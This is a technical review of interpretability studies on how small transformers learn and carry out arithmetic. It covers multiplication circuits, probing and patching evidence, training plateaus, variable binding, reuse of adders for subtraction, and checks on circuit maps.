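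To measure the fit, Bai and colleagues took lists of ten numbers, one per digit, and calculated how much of the variance these waves explain:

| Values fitted | Median R² |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.84 |
| Output weights of the final MLP | 0.95 |
| Final hidden states on 1,000 questions | 0.99 |

Five waves and a constant would explain about 56% of the variance in ten random numbers and 84% if the numbers were 0, 1, 2, …, 9, so the embedding figure alone can't distinguish a prism from digits spaced along a line. The 0.99 for the final scores is much stronger evidence. A list with a high score for one digit and equal scores for the other nine would reach only 0.56, so the final scores must vary smoothly in a few waves. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit after adding k = 3 and k = 4, but any ten numbers would then fit perfectly, because those waves bring the total to ten independent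 patterns.

The prism suits the last step because a digit's parity and its remainder modulo 5 together determine the digit. It is less suited to multiplication, since a linear readout from its three directions recovers only 21% of the variance in the size of a digit. Adding the k = 1 circle raises this to 84%, so the model probably needs the circle, or a nonlinear step, to get from the digit vectors to products.

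### Where does the multiplication happen?

Bai and colleagues say the heads implement the partial products by forming Minkowski sums. But a product is not additive, so something nonlinear still has to multiply the two digits after the head brings them together. Bai and colleagues do not identify which part does this.

They trained linear probes to predict the running value from the stream in the second layer, between its attention heads and its MLP, and the predictions followed the true values closely. A high correlation alone would be weak evidence of multiplication. Even if the stream held only the separate digits, the best linear estimate of a·b for random digits, 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25, would explain 83% of the variance. The size of the errors is more informative. For the three products in column 2, the estimate from separate digits would typically be off by about 14, so a probe that does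 much better must be reading products that the model had already computed before that MLP.

The first layer's MLP most likely computes the product at each storage position, since it acts after the first-layer heads have brought a pair of digits together and before the second-layer heads fetch the result. A second model that Bai and colleagues trained, which reached 99% accuracy, supports this. During training, they required a linear readout from two second-layer heads to predict the running value, and those heads could supply it accurately only if the products already existed. Attention weights that vary with the digits could also create products, but the regular clusters make this less likely. Chen and colleagues also attribute the combining step to the MLP in their one-layer model of modular multiplication.

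The second model also shows that arrangements other than the tree can work. Its first layer picks out digit pairs in much the same way, but one of its second-layer heads attends to all the relevant operand digits at once. The information that head copies from the first operand can't include a product, because the second operand comes later in the sequence.

The probes are weaker evidence about carrying. The sum sₖ + sₖ₋₁/10 + sₖ₋₂/100 + … exceeds the running value by less than 1. At the hundreds digit of 12×34, for example, the sum is 4.08 and the running value is 4. So if a position holds the partial products in readable form, a linear probe could predict the running value to within half a unit even if the network had not resolved a single carry.

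### From reading a value to changing it

Bai and colleagues also changed one digit of the question at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. In the successful model, the scores for the middle answer digits responded to all the operand digits they depend on. This test intervenes only on the input, and any model that always answers correctly must respond to those digits, whatever its method, so the test is useful mainly for showing what a failing model ignores. The evidence for the storage tree comes from attention maps, the evidence for the Minkowski sums and the prism comes from geometry, and the evidence for the running value comes from probes. None of this evidence shows that the model uses a particular stored value.

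A probe can recover a quantity at a position even when the model doesn't pass that quantity on from there. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to give digit D of a number N written in base B, which is ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B. A linear probe recovered N/Bᴰ at the position of D with an R² of 0.96, but the output positions took only D from there. They tested this by replacing everything the output positions read from that position with values from another question. When the other question differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the answer switched to that of the other question 99.84% of the time. Some of these quantities were easy to decode even before training.

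The same kind of swap would test the storage tree. In 12×34, a₁·b₁ is 3, and in 12×44 it is 4. If one position stores only this pair, patching its value from the second question into the first should add 100 to the answer and give 508, which is wrong for both questions. If the tens digit also changed, the position would also supply a₀·b₁. One could test whether the first MLP multiplies by patching its output at that position but not the attention output. The digit should change only if the second layer reads the MLP's result.

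Satariyan and colleagues ran a comparable test on the carries in their six-layer model, which writes the highest digit first with a space before each digit. The states at the space before a middle digit form a ring, and the angle around the ring follows the carry into that column, from 0 to 30. To test whether the model uses this state, they paired questions that had carries of 10 and 5 but nearly always the same column sum, and patched the state at the space before digit 3. The digit changed to the one implied by the new carry in 46% of cases when they patched after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Patching other positions at those depths had almost no effect.

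The test can't show whether the space holds the carry or the running value, because the two differ by exactly the column sum, and the column sums match. Satariyan and colleagues suggest using pairs whose column sums differ modulo 10.

The model handles the carry for digit 4 in a way that resembles storing and fetching. After the third and fourth layers, patching the space before digit 4 did nothing, but patching the space before digit 5, which the model writes first, changed digit 4 as predicted in 36% to 39% of cases. The carry into column 4 also affects digit 5, so it is needed at that earlier position anyway. By the fifth layer, some of the effect had moved to the space before digit 4, where patching changed the digit as predicted in 15% of cases. The experiment locates the stored carry at two depths, but Satariyan and colleagues have not identified the heads that move it.

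## What training finds and what it misses

The storing-and-fetching model described earlier shows that two layers are enough to multiply two four-digit numbers. But when Bai and colleagues trained a network of the same shape on questions and answers alone, it got only about 1% of the answers right. Training can therefore fail to find a circuit that the network could hold. It changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, so it favours parts of a circuit that improve the answers immediately. The order in which models learn to add gives some idea of which parts those are.

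### Digit sums before carries

Quirke and Barez tracked the loss of their one-layer addition model separately for each answer digit. The curves fall at different times, so they conclude that the model learns the digits semi-independently. They also split the questions into three groups by whether the digit needs only the sum of its own column, a carry from the column to its right, or a carry that has passed through a column summing to 9. For the thousands digit, the loss starts equally high on the first two groups. It then drops quickly on both, with the second group lagging, before falling more slowly. The loss on the third group stays noisy.

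They had expected this order, because a correct carry is of little use until the digit sum is right. But the lag isn't inevitable. A carry occurs about half the time, so a network that had learned the digit sum but not the carry would minimise its loss by splitting its probability between two neighbouring digits. Its loss would then be the same with and without a carry. The lag suggests that the network first outputs the digit sum without a carry and later learns to correct for carries.

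Qiu and colleagues found the same lag in their one-layer addition models. In models trained to multiply by a single digit, they saw a longer sequence of stages. The loss fell first for products that produce no carry, then for products that do, along with the carry itself. After a long plateau, the models learned to add an incoming carry, and finally learned to handle carries that cause further carries.

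### Which digit comes first?

Qiu and colleagues report that in five-digit addition, the units digit converges much faster than the others. They compare this to human learners, who master easy steps before hard ones. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) report almost the opposite for a six-layer model with 10.6 million parameters, trained to add four numbers below 1000. The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, regardless of which end of the answer it wrote first. They found the same order when adding two numbers, in models of up to 100 million parameters, and in a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the task.

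| Study | Task | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Quirke and Barez | Two five-digit numbers | Leading digit first, units also fast, middle slower |
| Qiu and colleagues | Two five-digit numbers | Units first |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two or four numbers below 1000 | Highest to lowest |
| Gopalani and Hu | Two numbers of up to four digits | Leading digit first |
| Qiu and colleagues | Five digits times one digit | Both ends first |
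| Zhao and colleagues | Up to 40 digits times one digit | Both ends first, then mostly from the top down |

The studies agree on multiplication by a single digit and disagree on addition. Part of the disagreement arises because the leading digit of a sum is itself a carry. When adding two numbers, a model can get this digit right about 95% of the time by applying a threshold to the top digit pair alone. The units digit depends on a single pair, but it requires wrapping from 9 to 0. The middle digits require both wrapping and a carry. This explains why the one-layer models learn the leading and units digits early, but not why the units digit is learned last in Zhao and colleagues' study.

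Zhao and colleagues' own explanation starts from correlations. Suppose one of the two units digits is a 2. The other could be anything, so the 2 alone gives no information about the answer digit. But if the column is known to carry, the other digit must be 8 or 9, so the answer digit must be 0 or 1. A single digit therefore becomes informative once the model has some information about the carry out of its column, which affects the next answer digit to the left. They proved this for uniformly random digits, and also found that the loss dropped when the model's predictions began to match these correlations.

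Two interventions support the idea. In the first, the training answers were written units first, with a random digit in the thousands place, and the model never learned the lower digits. The random labels might have disrupted training in some other way, so the second intervention restored the correct answers but ignored errors on the thousands digit. After 800,000 steps, the three lower digits were still wrong about 90% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Randomising the units digit instead did not harm learning of the other digits.

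The dependence is weaker when the model writes the highest digit first. Randomising the hundreds digit then made the model take about five times as long to learn the tens and units, but it did learn them. A pair of digits also determines the digit sum without the carry, so a network that learns pairs directly, as the one-layer models may, need not follow this order. The studies also differ in model depth and choice of training questions, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

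### Multiplication from questions and answers alone

Bai and colleagues trained their failing model on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the units first. After 13 passes through the data, it got about 1% of answers and 81% of individual digits right, and it had not improved after 60. A model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better. Accuracy was just as low on the training questions, so the models had not memorised their data.

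The loss on the answer digits c₀, c₁ and c₇, numbered from the units digit, dropped to near zero almost immediately, and c₂ followed later. The model never learned c₃ to c₆. Bai and colleagues also measured the size of each digit's gradient, which indicates how strongly errors on that digit affect the weight updates. For the digits the model learned, the gradient rose briefly and then vanished along with the loss. For c₃ to c₆, the gradients persisted but the loss stayed level.

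This rules out the simplest explanation, that no training signal from the middle digits reaches the weights. The curves establish that there is a long plateau. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model is stuck in a local optimum, where every small change increases the loss, but the curves don't prove that, because a gradient of steady size can also be noise that points in a different direction for each batch.

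The 81% figure looks too high. If four of the eight digits are always right, the other four must be right about 62% of the time, and several per cent of whole answers should be correct. If the count included the fixed delimiter symbols before the answer, the middle digits would be right only about 30% of the time, which fits the 1% much better. A one-layer model that Qiu and colleagues trained on five-digit numbers shows the pattern more clearly. It always got the units digit right and the leading digit right 91% of the time, but four digits in the middle were right only about 10% of the time.

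A short calculation suggests why the middle is so hard. The column for c₃ contains four partial products. Suppose the model knows the incoming carry and some of the products, and has to guess the answer digit:

| Products still unknown | Best guess is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 12% |

Learning the first product, or even the second, hardly improves the answer. Until most of the other parts exist, training therefore does little to preserve a part that computes one product.

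Several of these papers open with the failures of large language models. Qiu and colleagues report that GPT-4 got 5% of five-digit products right, and Bai and colleagues mention GPT-4 and Llama 3.2. These examples are from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how well current models do arithmetic.

### Supplying the intermediate steps

The successful model of Bai and colleagues learned by implicit chain of thought. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced the version of this method that Bai and colleagues used. The model first learns to write out the steps of long multiplication (48 and 360 for 12×34) before the answer. Training then deletes the steps from the left, a few tokens at a time, until only the question and the answer remain. Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the data and included running totals in the written steps. The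 finished model has no more layers or positions than the one that failed, so the written steps must have helped it find better weights.

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 117 million parameters, on 808,000 questions for each length:

| Digits in each operand | Answers only | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
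| 9 | 0% | 99% |

The method is fragile because each deletion changes the task abruptly. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser each time and occasionally removed extra tokens in advance. Results were worse when they removed 16 tokens per pass instead of 8, or deleted from the right. With 11-digit operands, the model still needed some of the steps written out.

Their baselines also show that training on answers alone doesn't always fail as badly as it did for Bai and colleagues. GPT-2 Small reached 29% on four-digit operands with ten times as many questions. MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic, reached 80% with 100 million parameters and 95% with two billion. Scale may therefore help in some cases, even though going from 2 layers to 12 made no difference on 80,800 questions.

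The second remedy of Bai and colleagues needs no written steps. They kept the two-layer network and added a term to the loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ · (error in predicting ĉₖ)²

Here ĉₖ is the running value (the column sum plus the incoming carry), and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The model trained with this term is the second one described earlier, which reached 99% accuracy. It learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, as the failing model had, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅. The extra term rewards the network for getting closer to the right running value even when the answer digit is still wrong. But it works only because the researchers already knew which intermediate value to train the network to predict.

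### Digit order, depth and easy questions

The best-known way to help small transformers learn addition is to write the units digit of the answer first. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that a 10.6-million-parameter model never reached 100% accuracy on three-digit addition with the answer in the usual order, but did with the answer reversed. However, the reversed examples also had a marker at each end, so the comparison changed two things. They also found that such a marker can replace zero-padding, which improved accuracy in both orders. Zhao and colleagues found that the reversed order slowed learning when there were four numbers to add.

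In multiplication, reversal isn't sufficient, since the failing model of Bai and colleagues already wrote the units first. It helps in combination with other changes. Qiu and colleagues report these accuracies for five-digit operands:

| Layers | Highest digit first | Units first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

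These models apparently also trained on additional easy questions, in which all but one of the multiplier's digits are fixed at zero. In a separate test, extra depth alone gave 1.6%, depth with reversal 8.7%, depth with easy questions 64.9%, and all three together 99.9%. The 64.9% matches the eight-layer entry in the table. Qiu and colleagues (2026) list 79.1% as the effect of depth alone, which probably overstates it.

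In easy questions, each column has only one partial product, so the model can learn products before it has to add them. Qiu and colleagues found that a model trained on full multiplication without easy questions did badly even when the multiplier had a single digit. Too many easy questions also lowered accuracy, because the model had too little practice on hard ones.

### Spaces between the digits

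Satariyan and colleagues changed the format instead. They trained a six-layer decoder with four heads per layer and 4.8 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on a million products of numbers from 0 to 9999. The model wrote the highest digit first, with no intermediate steps, and a space separated every pair of neighbouring digits:

0 0 1 2 * 0 0 3 4 = 0 0 0 0 0 4 0 8

Three runs with spaces, each from a different random start, got 89%, 80% and 78% of 2,000 test questions exactly right. The model learned the outermost digits first and c₃ and c₄ last. The control without spaces got 1% right, and its middle digits never converged, even though its training curves cover twice as many steps.

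The adjustment to the training data mentioned earlier made every number of carries from zero to seven common, counting one for each answer column that receives a nonzero carry. By direct calculation, about 30% of uniformly drawn questions have a carry into all seven columns, and very few have none. This contradicts the explanation by Satariyan and colleagues that questions with many carries are rare under uniform sampling. The adjustment may therefore have helped mainly by adding easy questions.

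In the model's input embeddings, the digits 0 to 9 lie in order on a circle, with the space at its centre. By the fourth layer, the states at the spaces in the answer form the carry rings described earlier, one for each column. These states cover only short arcs when a question has no carries and nearly close the rings when it has seven, because the range of carries differs while the code stays the same. In columns near the units, where carries take few values, the states form only arcs even in questions with many carries.

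After the last layer, the states group by answer digit and no longer follow the carry. The answer digit depends only on the last digit of the carry, so a ring that runs from 0 to 30 holds more information than that column needs. The patching described earlier confirms that the model uses the state at the space, at least for some columns.

The remaining errors are mostly in c₃ and c₄ and are nearly always off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would produce such errors, as would a small angular error on the circle of digits.

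The spaces have a large effect, but the control was run only once, and an unlucky start could have contributed to the 1%. Spaces also change several things at once, including nearly doubling the number of positions and separating the position that predicts a digit from the one that holds the previous digit. Satariyan and colleagues propose putting spaces only in the answer or only in the question, trying another filler token, and repeating the control from several starts.

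### Distance, room or rare carries?

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to missing long-range links. In their failing model, changing an early digit of the question had too little effect on the scores for the middle answer digits. But any model that can't compute those digits would show the same weak effect, whatever the cause. Wei points out that attention can connect any two tokens in a single step, so distance alone should not be an obstacle, and instead blames the one-line layout and the fixed number of layers.

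The order of learning also counts against distance:

| Answer digit | Products in its column | Products that can affect it | Answers only | Extra loss | Spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 1 | 1 | early | early | first |
| c₁ | 2 | 3 | early | early | second |
| c₂ | 3 | 6 | later | middle | third |
| c₃ | 4 | 10 | never | middle | last |
| c₄ | 3 | 13 | never | middle | last |
| c₅ | 2 | 15 | never | last | third |
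| c₆ | 1 | 16 | never | middle | second |
| c₇ | 0 | 16 | early | early | first |

Every model learned c₇ early, even though all sixteen products can affect it, probably because the leading digits of the operands nearly determine it. Digits are hard to learn when they depend on the exact sum of many terms.

Too little room for computation is a better explanation, and it fits the benefits of depth and spaces. It also fits a failure reported in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026). A six-layer model wrote out its partial products correctly but then had to add as many as nine of them in one step. It got no multi-digit products right, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. For 983×43, it ended with 43992 instead of 42269. But lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because the extra loss raised the accuracy of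 Bai and colleagues' network from 1% to 99% without adding a layer or a position.

The rarity of carries is the weakest explanation for failures at multiplication, where carries are common. It matters more in addition, where long cascades of carries are rare. Even there, adding more cascades to the training data did not fix Quirke and Barez's one-layer model.

I think the main problem is that training on answers alone gives the model too little credit for partial progress. Written steps, an extra loss on the running value and easy questions all reward the model for getting one part right before the others work. Extra layers and positions may help by giving training more ways to reach a solution. One could test this explanation by training the model of Satariyan and colleagues without spaces but with the extra loss on the running value. If it learned the middle digits, the spaces would not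 be essential, and what the model had lacked would be a training target for the intermediate step.

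## How one arithmetic circuit serves variables, addition and subtraction

Easy questions help a model learn one part of a multiplication circuit first. A part that already works may also be useful for other kinds of question. For example, an adding circuit could take one of its numbers from earlier in the text, and a node that combines a digit pair for addition could also combine one for subtraction.

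### Adding a number that has a name

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous trained a transformer on addition modulo 59 in which either operand, or both, could be one of twelve variables set earlier in the sequence. The question b=17, b+19 looks like this, with padding tokens at random places among the assignments:

b 17 … + b 19 =

The network has two layers with one attention head each. The first layer has no MLP, because the researchers found that the task didn't need one. They also left out biases and layer normalisation, which makes the weights easier to analyse. The trained model gets from the question to 36 in three steps:

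| Step | At the position of 17 | At "=" |
|---|---|---|
| First layer's attention | Copies the name b from the token before it | Copies b and 19 from the two operand positions |
| Second layer's attention | – | Finds the number labelled b and copies 17, along with 19 |
| Second layer's MLP | – | Turns the pair into 36 |

The second step works because both positions now contain a copy of b, which is part of the query at "=" and part of the key at 17. The researchers computed the match score for every pair of variables and found that it was highest when the two variables were the same.

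The circuit described earlier for completing A B C A B needs only K-composition, because the last token is already the one to search for. Here, the model must first copy the variable name to the "=" position, so the circuit also needs Q-composition.

### Testing the adding part alone

If a variable only determines where a number comes from, the MLP should receive the same input for b+19, when b is 17, as for 17+19. The researchers compared the vectors entering the MLP in sequences with the same underlying sum. The vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1, the value for vectors that point the same way. They were also very similar to the plain sum of what the second head copies from the two numbers.

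Similar vectors could still differ in a small way that matters, so a test that removes the rest of the network is more convincing. Exoo and colleagues fed the MLP only the sum of the two copied number vectors, without any sequence, and got the right answer for all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%). They also found that linear probes could predict the answer after the MLP but not before it. The probe result adds little, because probes before the MLP can only produce additive scores, which can't wrap around.

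The MLP appears to use waves, as the single-token models do. In the neuron the researchers show, the input closely matches a wave in one operand plus a wave in the other. Since both operands pass through the same matrices and enter the sum equally, the two waves must have the same phase. This places the model among the networks whose pairs fill a disc.

The researchers also removed about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if "1+3" was missing, "c=1, c+3" and "c=3, 1+c" were too. The model got 99.4% of the missing sums right. Seeing the reversed pair in training, such as 3+1 for 1+3, can't account for this accuracy. If the researchers chose the missing pairs independently, only about 70% of the missing sums would have their reverse in training.

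Some variables never appeared in one of the two operand positions during training. For example, b was never the first operand. The model scored 99.6% on questions that put variables in positions where it had never seen them, such as b+19.

In separate runs, the model had to train on about a quarter of all number pairs to add the rest correctly. To handle two variables at once, it needed about one two-variable question for every five with plain numbers. The researchers measured both thresholds after 30,000 training steps. Networks often generalise late on modular addition, so longer training might lower both thresholds.

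### Addition first, variables later

The model learned to add plain numbers before it could use variables:

| Phase | Main change | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Accuracy on plain numbers reaches 100% | First 5,000 |
| Variables | Accuracy with variables rises sharply | 5,300 to 5,400 |
| Refinement | Accuracy on the held-out operand places catches up | 14,500 to 16,000 |

By the end of the first phase, a probe at the position of a variable's number could already identify the variable's name about 80% of the time. But "=" still attended only to operands that were plain numbers. During the sharp rise, it began to attend to both operand positions, and the second layer's match scores became much higher for identical names than for different ones.

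The last improvement came mostly from one variable, b. Until about step 14,500, the model failed on every question with b as the second operand, because "=" attended too weakly to b in the first layer and then missed b's number in the second. The paper describes the data as excluding b as the first operand, but explains the failure as if b had been held out as the second.

Exoo and colleagues analysed the internals of only one training run, though they expect the findings to hold for others. Their accuracy curves for a second run show the same sudden improvements at different times. In that run, accuracy lagged when the variable k was the first operand, so which inputs lag depends on the run.

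They also proved, for a simplified network, that a working adder can provide the training signal for matching names. They assumed that the first layer already copied the names and that the MLP already added, then took one gradient step on questions with a single variable. The largest change to the attention weights linked each name to itself, because attending more to the right number raises the score of the right sum. The proof requires sequences much longer than the number of variables. The trained model had 16 tokens and 12 variables, so the proof shows how this kind of learning can happen but doesn't cover that model.

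Variables can also refer to other variables. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer model on 17-line programs that involved no arithmetic. Finding an answer might require following w=j, j=k and k=2 while ignoring irrelevant assignments. The model first guessed digits at random and got about 12% right. It then reached 56% by favouring numbers on the first two lines, where the answers to long chains often were. Finally, it learned to follow chains and scored over 99.9%.

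Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and patched the resulting internal values into the original run. In most programs, the number moved from one assignment in the chain to the next as it passed through the layers. But when the answer to a longer chain was on the first line, the model sent it almost directly to the end, as the shortcut it had learned earlier would. The model had added the general method to this shortcut and still used both. A model with near-perfect accuracy may therefore still handle different questions in different ways.

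### Turning an adder into a subtractor

In the model of Exoo and colleagues, the part that adds performs the same function whatever the operands are. Quirke and colleagues adapted existing addition parts to handle subtraction as well. They copied the weights of an accurate addition model into the first two layers and first three heads of a new, usually larger network, then trained the whole network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

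The researchers treat subtraction with a negative answer, whose digits come from b−a, as a separate kind of question. In one of these mixed models, 96 nodes were useful, and half of them came from the addition model:

| Kind of question | Inserted nodes used (of 48) | New nodes used (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 29 | 24 |

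These counts imply that at least 34 inserted nodes serve both addition and positive-answer subtraction, and that at least 15 serve all three kinds of question. Addition also came to depend on 19 nodes that weren't in the original adder.

Quirke and colleagues found that the nodes that had computed the digit sum now compute three results for each digit pair. For 7 and 3, these are 0 (7+3), 4 (7−3) and 6 (3−7), all modulo 10. They suggest that these nodes compute all three whatever the question, and that later parts of the model select the one needed. Some nodes that had detected carries now also detect borrows.

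The two differences always add to 0 modulo 10, so either one determines the other. The digit sum and one difference together narrow the 100 possible pairs to two. For example, the pair 2 and 8 gives the same three results as 7 and 3.

A head that only delivers both digits would therefore be hard to distinguish from one that computes three results, because ablating either would damage all three kinds of question. All three results wrap around at 10, so computing them requires a nonlinear step. The first-layer MLP could provide that step, but by then it may also have access to the operation and produce only the result the question requires.

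One could test the account of Quirke and colleagues by applying a linear probe to that MLP's output during addition questions. If the account is right, the probe should be able to read the difference, even though the question doesn't require it. The probe could not do this if the output contained only the separate digits.

### Does starting from an adder help?

Quirke and colleagues also trained mixed models from scratch. The table compares models with three layers and four heads per layer by their errors per million questions:

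| Digits | From scratch: addition | From scratch: subtraction | From an adder: addition | From an adder: subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 50 | 1,196 |
| 9 | 1 | 33 | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 13 | 11,066 | 1,120 |

Starting from a model already trained on addition made no consistent difference. Models that started this way made fewer subtraction errors at 7 and 9 digits, but far more at 8 and 11. Each condition has only one model, and most of the compared pairs also differ in random seed or length of training. The 11-digit result is striking because the 11-digit addition-only model made just 2 errors per million. Training on subtraction can therefore damage the addition skill that the researchers inserted.

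Inserting a trained adder looks more helpful when the mixed model is compared with models trained only on subtraction. A six-digit subtraction model with two layers and three heads made 3,889 errors per million. A mixed model with the same shape and seed, started from an adder, made 5 per million. But the mixed model trained for 40,000 steps instead of 30,000. A subtraction-only model with another seed also made only 2 errors, so luck may account for much of the gap.

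Inserting an adder before training didn't reduce the number of useful heads either. Of two six-digit mixed models with the same shape, seed and number of training steps, the one trained from scratch had 54 (counted per position, as before), and the one that started from an adder had 72.

Quirke and colleagues tried to keep the inserted parts unchanged by copying the addition weights back every 100 training steps. A six-digit model made 3 errors per million in addition and 8 in subtraction when they restored only the attention heads. Another six-digit model, with the MLPs restored as well, made 17 errors per million in addition and 3,120 in subtraction. They conclude that this kind of intervention makes learning harder.

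The difference between the two models is consistent with how pair lookup divides the work between heads and MLPs. A head that fetches two digits for addition can fetch the same two for subtraction, but an MLP that turns them into a digit sum has to learn new outputs. Repeatedly restoring the MLP's old weights erases that learning, and the rest of the network has to adjust to each reset. However, the model with restored MLPs also had three heads per layer instead of four, which left no spare head in its first two layers to learn something new, so either change could explain its errors.

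### Choosing between the results

To pick the right result, the model has to know which kind of question it is answering. Once it has written the sign of the answer, it can get this from two tokens:

| Operator | Sign of the answer | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | Digit sum |
| − | + | a−b |
| − | − | b−a |

A transformer can look up an operator and a sign as a pair, just as it looks up two digits. In one six-digit model that does both addition and subtraction, a first-layer head attends to the operator and the sign at each position where the model predicts an answer digit, while other heads there fetch the digit pair.

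That model also uses a node at the first token of the question, when only one digit is available. Quirke and colleagues interpret this as a guess about the sign, since a first operand that begins with 8 or 9 is probably the larger one. With random operands, a leading 9 makes the answer positive about 95% of the time. But the node might only be storing the digit in a form that later heads can use, and showing that the model depends on the node doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

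The 2026 version of the paper examines how the selection works and finds that the borrow lies along one direction in the model's internal values, so shifting them along that direction can change whether a digit has 1 subtracted from it. The researchers also tried to switch the model between addition and subtraction by replacing its internal values and by shifting them along a single direction. They concluded that the choice of operation is spread over many dimensions, although both operations use the same part of the last layer to combine a digit with its carry or borrow.

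A borrow lowers a digit by 1 whatever the digit is, so one direction is enough to represent it. Changing a+b to a−b lowers the result by 2b, which modulo 10 can be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so no single shift of the answer works for every pair. A network could still store the operation as an on-off signal and use it to silence one set of MLP neurons or another, so the task doesn't require the spread-out code.

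Quirke and colleagues report medium to high confidence in the result on selection, but it comes from a single six-digit model, and another mixed model might have a simpler switch. Their map of the mixed model's subtraction circuit also missed some heads that deliver borrows, so the description of the selection process is still incomplete.

### Applying a new rule without calculating

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a model that learns what a function does from an example in the question. The task has colours instead of numbers. The model might receive these definitions:

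- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink

It then has to work out A S B. In the example, S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer is blue red blue.

The model has an encoder, which reads the whole question, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each has two layers with eight heads per layer. After training on 10,000 questions, it got 94% of 2,000 new ones right. Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads backwards from the output and describe three steps:

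1. In the example, each colour in the output gets the position of its letter. In B S D, the letter B is in place 1 and D in place 3, so "pink blue pink" becomes the pattern 3, 1, 3.
2. The new colours get the positions of their letters in the question, which makes red 1 and blue 3.
3. The decoder goes through the pattern one place at a time and copies the colour with the matching position.

The last step resembles the search for a variable in the model of Exoo and colleagues. The query and keys each contain a label, and the head copies from wherever the labels match. Here the labels are positions instead of names, so the same rule works for colours and letters in new combinations.

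To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position labels of the two arguments on the key side but not the query side. As predicted, the main output head moved its attention from the right colour to the other argument's colour. Shuffling the labels at random had no such systematic effect.

The swap changed the final answers less. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, but it should have fallen much further if every answer depended on this one route. Two other decoder heads do similar work, and removing any single head did little harm. The swap is good evidence for what the main head uses, but the model has more than one way to reach the answer.

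Tang and colleagues also used linear probes to look for a vector that identifies the function. The probes did no better than chance, though they could have missed another kind of code. The three steps don't need such a vector, because the pattern can stay spread over the colours in the example, with one position label on each.

A second model, with three encoder layers and three decoder layers, reached 96% on functions with up to five arguments. It had the same main heads, except that one head did what two had done in the original model. The method depends heavily on the format. When the researchers moved the function symbol to the front, so that A S B became S A B, the original model's accuracy dropped to chance. Each question applies only one function, so the model combines a known rule with new arguments but doesn't feed one function's result into another.

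### Feeding a circuit, sharing it, or moving tokens

Testing a part separately reveals more in some of these three arrangements than in others. In the variable model, researchers can test the adder on all 3,481 pairs and then check whether attention brings it the right numbers. Damage to the adder should affect every kind of question, while damage to the name matching should affect only questions with variables.

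In the mixed models, the shared nodes change when the network learns subtraction. Quirke and colleagues hoped that inserting a verified adder would make the larger model easier to verify. Most of the adder's nodes remain in use, so researchers know where to look, but the earlier checks no longer guarantee that addition works, as the 11-digit model's errors show. Researchers therefore have to test the old operation again after adding a new one.

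The colour model moves tokens without producing new values, since every colour in its answer already appears in the question. Moving tokens couldn't produce 36 from 17 and 19. Tang and colleagues contrast it with fixed transformations such as addition, which models often carry out in their MLPs. The variable model needs both. It uses matching to fetch 17 and an MLP to add 17 to 19.

Both kinds of matching work with new combinations of tokens but rely on a fixed layout. The colour model needs the function symbol to be in second place. In the variable model, "=" finds the operands partly by their absolute positions, so that model would probably also fail if the operands were moved to positions where they never appeared in training.

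## How circuit claims go wrong and how to check them

Quirke and colleagues found that their circuit map for models that do both addition and subtraction omitted some heads that deliver borrows. They found the omission with a test that anyone with a circuit map can run, and similar tests can catch several other common errors.

### Backups that hide one another

Quirke and colleagues made the map mostly by removing one node at a time and recording which answers went wrong. They then did the reverse, keeping only the mapped nodes and replacing every other node's output with its average. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

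| Mixed model | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 digits | 0.89 | about 0.5 | about 0.37 |
| 8 digits | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The sign was always right, so the model still chose the correct operation, but particular answer digits were wrong. The missing nodes were last-layer heads at the positions that predict those digits. Restoring about ten of them raised the subtraction score to at least 0.94. Adding ten random nodes made almost no difference, and random nodes helped only when about 80 were added.

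In the six-digit model, three heads deliver the same borrow. Patching all three with the opposite borrow changed the answer digit every time, but patching any one of them alone had almost no effect. The step function described earlier would explain this, since the other two heads can still push the signal past the threshold.

In the eight-digit model, a single head delivers the borrow, so redundancy among three heads can't explain why it is missing from the map. Information already in the residual stream may have served as a backup. Both results come from one model of each size.

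Testing every group of nodes is rarely practical. The five-digit addition model has 152 nodes, which form 573,800 groups of three. Keeping only the mapped nodes removes all unmapped backups at once, so a single test can show that the map is missing something, but not where the missing part is.

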